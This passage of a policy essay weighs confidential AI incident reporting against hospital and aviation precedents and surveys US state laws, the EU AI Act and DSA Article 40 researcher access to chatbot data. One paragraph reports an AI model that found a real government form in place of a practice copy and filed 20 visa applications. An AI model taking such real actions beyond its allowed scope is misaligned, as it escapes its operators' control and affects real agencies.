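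An injured patient can therefore find out which drug a nurse gave, but often can't find out that nurses had reported the same mix-up six times before, which could show that the hospital knew of the danger. Outside researchers can use data without identifying details or take part in federally approved projects, but they can't demand a particular hospital's reports.

The federal law can also keep reports from regulators. Illinois's licensing agency demanded that the pharmacy chain Walgreens hand over reports of medication errors involving three pharmacists, but a state appeals court ruled in 2012 that the law protected them. Florida's supreme court limited that protection in 2017, holding that a hospital can't use the federal law to withhold records of errors that state law requires it to keep.

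### Telling the patient

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system took a more open approach. When someone made a claim, or staff found an injury themselves, it investigated. If it had made a mistake, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it hadn't, it explained why and was prepared to fight the claim.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared liability claims and costs before and after the introduction of a medical error disclosure program.

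| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

These are large improvements, but the program may not be the only cause. The study had no comparison group, Michigan had limited malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years. Richard Boothman, who led the program, also co-wrote the study. Even so, the results are good evidence against the fear that admitting errors would lead to many more lawsuits.

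It is less clear whether patients benefited. The hospitals paid about 53 claims a year before the program and 32 afterward. The drop could mean the hospitals injured fewer people, or that some injured people accepted an explanation and went without money.

Staff kept reporting problems even though the hospital might tell patients what it learned. Incident reports rose from 2,660 in fiscal year 2001 to 15,650 in 2008. Michigan law already kept some internal hospital reviews out of court, however, so the increase doesn't show that such protection is unnecessary.

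Two later studies of Massachusetts hospitals with similar programs were also reassuring. Michelle Mello, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2017 that only 5% of the incidents the programs handled led to claims or lawsuits. The hospitals decided that 91% of the incidents didn't qualify for compensation, and the median payment for the rest was $75,000. In 2018 Kachalia, Kenneth Sands and colleagues compared four of the hospitals with others that had no such program, a comparison that wasn't possible in the Michigan study. Legal defense costs and the rate of new claims improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them.

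By contrast, laws that protect only apologies have done little to protect doctors. By 2019, 39 states had stopped plaintiffs from using certain apologies as evidence. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Viscusi studied eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons. Doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery were more likely to be sued in states with apology laws, and paid more on average to resolve a claim.

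An apology can alert a patient to an error, and most of these apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. A patient who hears "I'm so sorry" but gets no explanation or money may well call a lawyer. The Michigan program offered both an explanation and money, which is probably why its results were better.

### Proposals for AI

Several groups want similar protection for reports about AI. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a voluntary federal database with confidentiality guaranteed by law, where contributors could reveal their identity only to the database's staff. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends giving companies that report incidents a safe harbor and checking their reports against independent databases. The Linux Foundation plans an exchange where developers could share failures, mainly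 security incidents. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who once filed a report with NASA finds the plan's comparison with aviation sound.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that EU aviation law similarly combines mandatory reporting with removal of names and non-punitive treatment of the person reporting, and suggests something similar for the EU's AI Act. However, leniency from federal regulators wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits by families or state attorneys general, who have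 brought the main cases about harm to chatbot users.

Protected reporting suits some AI incidents. In one that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form but found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Like a pilot's altitude mistake, the error was unintended and did no apparent damage, and other developers could learn from it.

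Making reports anonymous would be much harder for AI companies than for airlines. ASIAS has data from 41 airlines, while only a few companies run well-known chatbots. If a report described a problem at a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users, readers could easily guess the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends broad categories instead of written accounts, which would help with privacy but lose important detail. In 2017, for example, an airline crew mistakenly landed on a taxiway. According to the FAA, the crew's account explained that the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A form that recorded only "wrong landing surface" would not have helped anyone find the box.

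The pilots' waiver also covers less than AI companies might hope. It excludes deliberate violations, and a company that launches a chatbot despite a known weakness has made a deliberate choice. It excludes accidents too, and the closest equivalent of an accident is a user's death. Under NASA's rules, accident reports go to investigators with the names still on them, so a faithful copy of the system would not shield OpenAI's records about Adam Raine.

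After an air accident, the NTSB investigates and publishes what it finds. US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of damages suits but lets plaintiffs use its factual reports. AI has no comparable investigator. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents or investigates them independently. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reporting from liability and to create independent investigators. Separating reporting from liability without creating those investigators would leave injured people worse off.

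If a similar law protected AI incident reports, people harmed by AI would lose access to more evidence than patients do under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A patient has a medical record, but only the company has the safety flags, the version of the model that replied and the dates of any changes. The law should treat these records like a medical record and leave them open to discovery. It could still protect what staff wrote afterward about why a safeguard failed and how to improve it.

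Internal studies would be the hardest case for confidential reporting. If a developer could protect a study of delusions by sending it to a confidential database, its lawyers could hide unwelcome findings more easily than through the disputed privilege claims in Meta's case. One solution would be to protect the staff's discussion of the results but require the company to publish the numbers within a set period, such as six months.

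### Who would do the reporting

A pilot decides alone whether to file a report, but at an AI company the decision would usually go through managers and lawyers, who would consider how the report might harm the company. A channel for individual employees would be closer to the aviation model. A researcher could use it to report, for example, that lawyers had redesigned a study so that it wouldn't find harm.

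But that researcher would fear the employer more than a regulator, so waiving government penalties would help little. Confidentiality would help more, although on a team of five, a detailed report could easily reveal who wrote it. The researcher would also need legal protection from retaliation. NASA says its system is not for whistleblowing, and Price found that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems even though they had a confidential channel.

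Companies cannot report every AI incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting partly because people can now run capable models on their own computers. Developers may have no record of what these models did, so reports would have to come from users, victims and researchers.

The Michigan approach suits a company better, and a developer could adopt it without a new law. If OpenAI found that a bug had blocked alerts to 2,000 parents, it could tell all of them, explain what went wrong and offer compensation to any family harmed as a result. Deciding who qualified would be harder than it is for a hospital, which can usually work out whether the wrong drug injured a patient. A developer often can't tell whether an alert would have prevented the harm.

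A developer might also save less money than a hospital by being candid. Suppose a product injures 1,000 people and each lawsuit costs the company $1 million. Offering everyone $50,000 would cost $50 million, assuming everyone accepts. Silence would cost $100 million if 10% of them sued, but only $20 million if 2% did. The two options would cost the same at 5%. Many people harmed by a chatbot may never suspect it, so the share who sue could well be below 5%, and the Michigan results would then be a poor guide to what candor would cost AI developers.

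## What the law now makes AI developers disclose

AI developers have to disclose some things even when they don't benefit from doing so. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Most of the required disclosures concern disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so they will reveal very little about whether chatbots worsen psychosis. An EU law on researchers' access to data could help much more, but it may not cover ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

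### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish its intended uses, its restrictions and a summary of their risk assessments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

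Large developers must also report to the state on risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from these reports about models the public hasn't heard of. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

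Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Adam Raine's death would almost certainly not have counted as a critical safety incident. Those include any loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, but his parents don't allege that OpenAI lost control of ChatGPT. The law also covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapons attack or a cyberattack. If one chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each would be a separate incident, so together they would not qualify as a catastrophe.

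Even when an incident counts, outside researchers won't see the report, because the law exempts it from public records requests, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials may share it with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The reports may not contain much. The law's text on CounselStack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without company names.

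Delaney and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. It differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither state sets a minimum standard for the safety plan. A developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it described, so it could comply by following a weak plan. The plan could also leave out mental health.

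Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check a company's statements against its records, which a reader of a published plan can't do. But if the auditor only checks compliance with a plan for catastrophic risks, it will have no reason to examine records of flagged conversations.

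An annual audit may also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its safeguards can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They also want standard contracts that keep companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a public-interest body to oversee the auditors.

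All three states focus on large frontier developers, which makes sense for the risk of biological weapons but not for harm to mental health. A small company can harm users with a companion app built on someone else's model. Character.AI, whose maker several families have sued, probably falls below the revenue threshold.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees who work on critical safety incidents and warn of a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. An employee who reported that lawyers had weakened a study of teenagers' distress would probably have to rely on other laws.

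### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Delaney and colleagues point out that the code applies only to signatories, though other developers still have to show that they comply with the act.

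The code is broader than the American laws in that it covers harm to individuals. Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health, including mental health, within 15 days. They must report even if they only think it reasonably likely that the model led to the harm. On a plain reading, this could include a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot.

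The reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the code doesn't require developers to publish them. They could still help researchers if the office published yearly counts by type of harm. But chat logs usually don't show whether a user died, so the office would hear mostly about cases that had already reached the press or a court.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is much closer to what researchers need. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It probably covers ChatGPT, though OpenAI could argue otherwise. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

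From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must describe their protocols and say how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The reports must not include personal information.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, as it was when OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagreed about hotlines for teenagers. A company that reports more referrals than a rival may have more users in crisis and refer a smaller share of them. A company could also raise its count by showing a hotline whenever a user mentions feeling sad.

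Companies would solve much of the problem if they also reported how many users their chatbots had, how many of those users their software flagged for suicidal thoughts, and how often the software is wrong. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies report how often the chatbot, rather than the user, brought up suicide. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, although it would have shown more about the chatbots' behavior than a count of referrals does.

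Enforcement of the reporting duty also looks weak. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it is hard to see how a user could prove that a missing annual report injured them.

### How a researcher gets data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers obtain a company's internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has formally designated them. The procedure has five steps:

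1. The researcher applies through an online portal. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the application can go to the regulator where the company has its EU base or to the one in the researcher's own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, decides on requests to OpenAI.
2. The regulator checks seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, show that the data are necessary and proportionate, use them only for the approved research, and publish the results free of charge.
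3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. It has 80 working days for the check and the request together, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The company can also ask for mediation.
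5. The company provides the data on terms that the regulator sets. The detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, let companies suggest terms but don't bind the regulator to accept them.

Companies can object only on much narrower grounds than the reasons they usually give for withholding data. A company can't refuse because a study might embarrass it or help someone sue. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* says that a company may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law if it believes the researcher isn't entitled to any data. The same guide notes that the regulator can withdraw access if researchers break the terms.

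The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include serious harm to people's mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so a study of chatbots and psychosis would fit. Researchers can also investigate whether a company's safeguards work. The detailed rules give the results of experiments on new features as an example of data researchers might request. These results could supply a comparison group, which outside studies of severe harm usually lack.

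### The first applications

The Irish regulator expected heavy demand. In a survey described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*, 103 researchers planned 602 applications in the first year, about six each.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot on data access. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of the seven conditions, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The rejection may have had more to do with the procedure being new than with the team, but a researcher without legal help could easily make the same mistakes.

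The system was slow to produce any data. In May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, regulators met companies "to facilitate the launch of the first requests," according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). By September, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using the procedure to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

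A researcher who applied for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 might wait until about the end of April for the regulator to send a request, and until early June if OpenAI objected. By then OpenAI would probably have changed the model, so the researcher should ask for data on specific past versions.

### Whether ChatGPT is covered

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The extra duties, including those in Article 40, apply from January 2027. OpenAI could then be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaking them. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

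The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but it may not cover conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. Asking ChatGPT to name the candidates would now fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for might not.

The same distinction could exclude most of what a psychiatrist wants to study. A user who spends four hours telling ChatGPT about a cosmic mission may never trigger a web search, as a request for a list of local therapists would.

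There is a good argument that researchers should get these conversations too. The law makes OpenAI assess risks from its service and "related systems," and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the chat function could qualify as one of those systems. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service," says that the Commission can investigate related systems where applicable, and lists mental well-being among the risks that the designated services must assess.

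But Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. OpenAI could cite this precedent to argue that conversations with ChatGPT are more like messages than search results. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT writes half of each conversation, while Snapchat only delivers what its users write.

The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a platform instead. Stan argues that this would have treated the model's replies as other people's content, and platform law generally shields companies from liability for such content. That designation might have given researchers clearer access to conversations but made it harder for injured users to sue.

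Article 40 also gives researchers a right to a service's publicly accessible data without the full vetting. This works well for social networks, where many posts are public, but it would help little with studies of psychosis because almost all ChatGPT conversations are private.

OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, but other companies have had little success. Peers reports that the EU's General Court rejected challenges from Zalando and Amazon, which have both appealed, and another from the porn site Stripchat in October 2026.

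Even without Article 40, the DSA will make OpenAI publish its risk assessment and an independent audit. The first companies under these rules published theirs about 15 months after their duties began. On the same schedule, OpenAI would publish its own around April 2028.

### Penalties for refusing researchers

The Commission has fined one company, Elon Musk's social network X, partly over researcher access. The €120 million fine, issued on December 5, 2025, was the Commission's first for breaking the DSA, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) reports that about €40 million of it concerned researchers' access to data. The Commission found that X had prevented researchers from collecting data independently and had filled its own access procedure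 with obstacles. X got 90 working days to fix this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, and has appealed the decision.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that both companies failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. In November 2026 Meta made binding commitments on other parts of the case: how users report illegal content and how they appeal moderation decisions. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers.

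These cases all concern public data. They show that the Commission will punish a company for obstructing researchers, but they don't show how it would respond if OpenAI refused to provide records of private conversations. OpenAI would have much stronger privacy arguments than X did.

### What regulators can demand for themselves

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release, and what they do to limit that harm.

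The answers could include what researchers want, but the FTC had apparently published no findings from them by early December 2026. It may need more time. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. The FTC also has to protect the companies' trade secrets, so the report might not give figures for each company.

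The federal government has been even less open about its tests of AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests cover users' mental health.

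### Catastrophes and everyday harm

| Rule | What it requires | Timing | Who sees the details | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State officials | Catastrophes and loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | State officials | Much the same |
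| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | The auditor | Mainly catastrophes |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk reports, incident reports | Incidents within 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Large-scale risks, plus individual deaths and serious harm |
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocols, number of referrals | Every year from July 2027 | The public | Suicide and self-harm |
| DSA Article 40 | Data for approved researchers | From January 2027 for ChatGPT | The researcher | Includes mental health, but perhaps only in web search |

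The American laws set their shortest reporting deadlines for events that may never happen. The only regular report they require on harms that families already describe in lawsuits is a yearly count of referrals. In October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published the share of its users who show signs of psychosis, which none of these rules requires a developer to do.

Part of this difference is sensible. A 15-day incident report suits a rare event that officials can investigate individually. If OpenAI had to report every user who shows signs of suicidal planning, it would file about 1.2 million reports a week. For common harms, regulators need rates and trends. But legislators have mostly not required these, so a developer can comply with SB 53 while publishing nothing about its users' mental health.

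### Objections to wider duties

Some opponents of state AI laws object that companies can't reasonably follow a different rule in every state. This is a reasonable concern for disclosure, because two states could define a suicidal conversation differently and make a company count its conversations twice. A shared definition would solve this without a federal ban on state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the same order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Reporting rules about teenagers may therefore have better political prospects than broader ones.

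A duty to publish studies could also discourage companies from running them, as Polinsky and Shavell showed. Requiring every large chatbot company to estimate the same few rates would mostly avoid this problem. However, legislators could overlook a new kind of harm, and companies might challenge the requirement as compelled speech.

Brundage and colleagues prefer audits to public disclosure for many safety details, because interpreting those details takes expertise as well as confidential access. That is a good reason to add audits to published figures but not to replace the figures, because an auditor hired for a few weeks won't pursue every question a psychiatrist or epidemiologist might ask.

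### Proposals to extend researchers' access

The Commission could extend access most quickly by stating that ChatGPT's chat function is a related system under the DSA. This would need no new law, though OpenAI might contest it in court. Other chatbots would remain outside Article 40 until the Commission designated them too, because requests can cover only very large platforms and search engines, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). A companion app with two million users would be far below the threshold of 45 million, even if its users were at much greater risk.

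The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators have repeatedly introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would let approved researchers study data from large social media companies, but Congress hasn't passed it. Legislators could add chatbots to a future version. They should decide which chatbots it covers by number of users and type of product, since a threshold based on computing power would miss most companion apps.

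Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 could be adapted more easily. It lets ministers create a scheme giving researchers access to data from services covered by British online safety rules, which already apply to some chatbots. Ministers would have to decide whether the scheme covers private conversations, and they could do so before any researcher applied.
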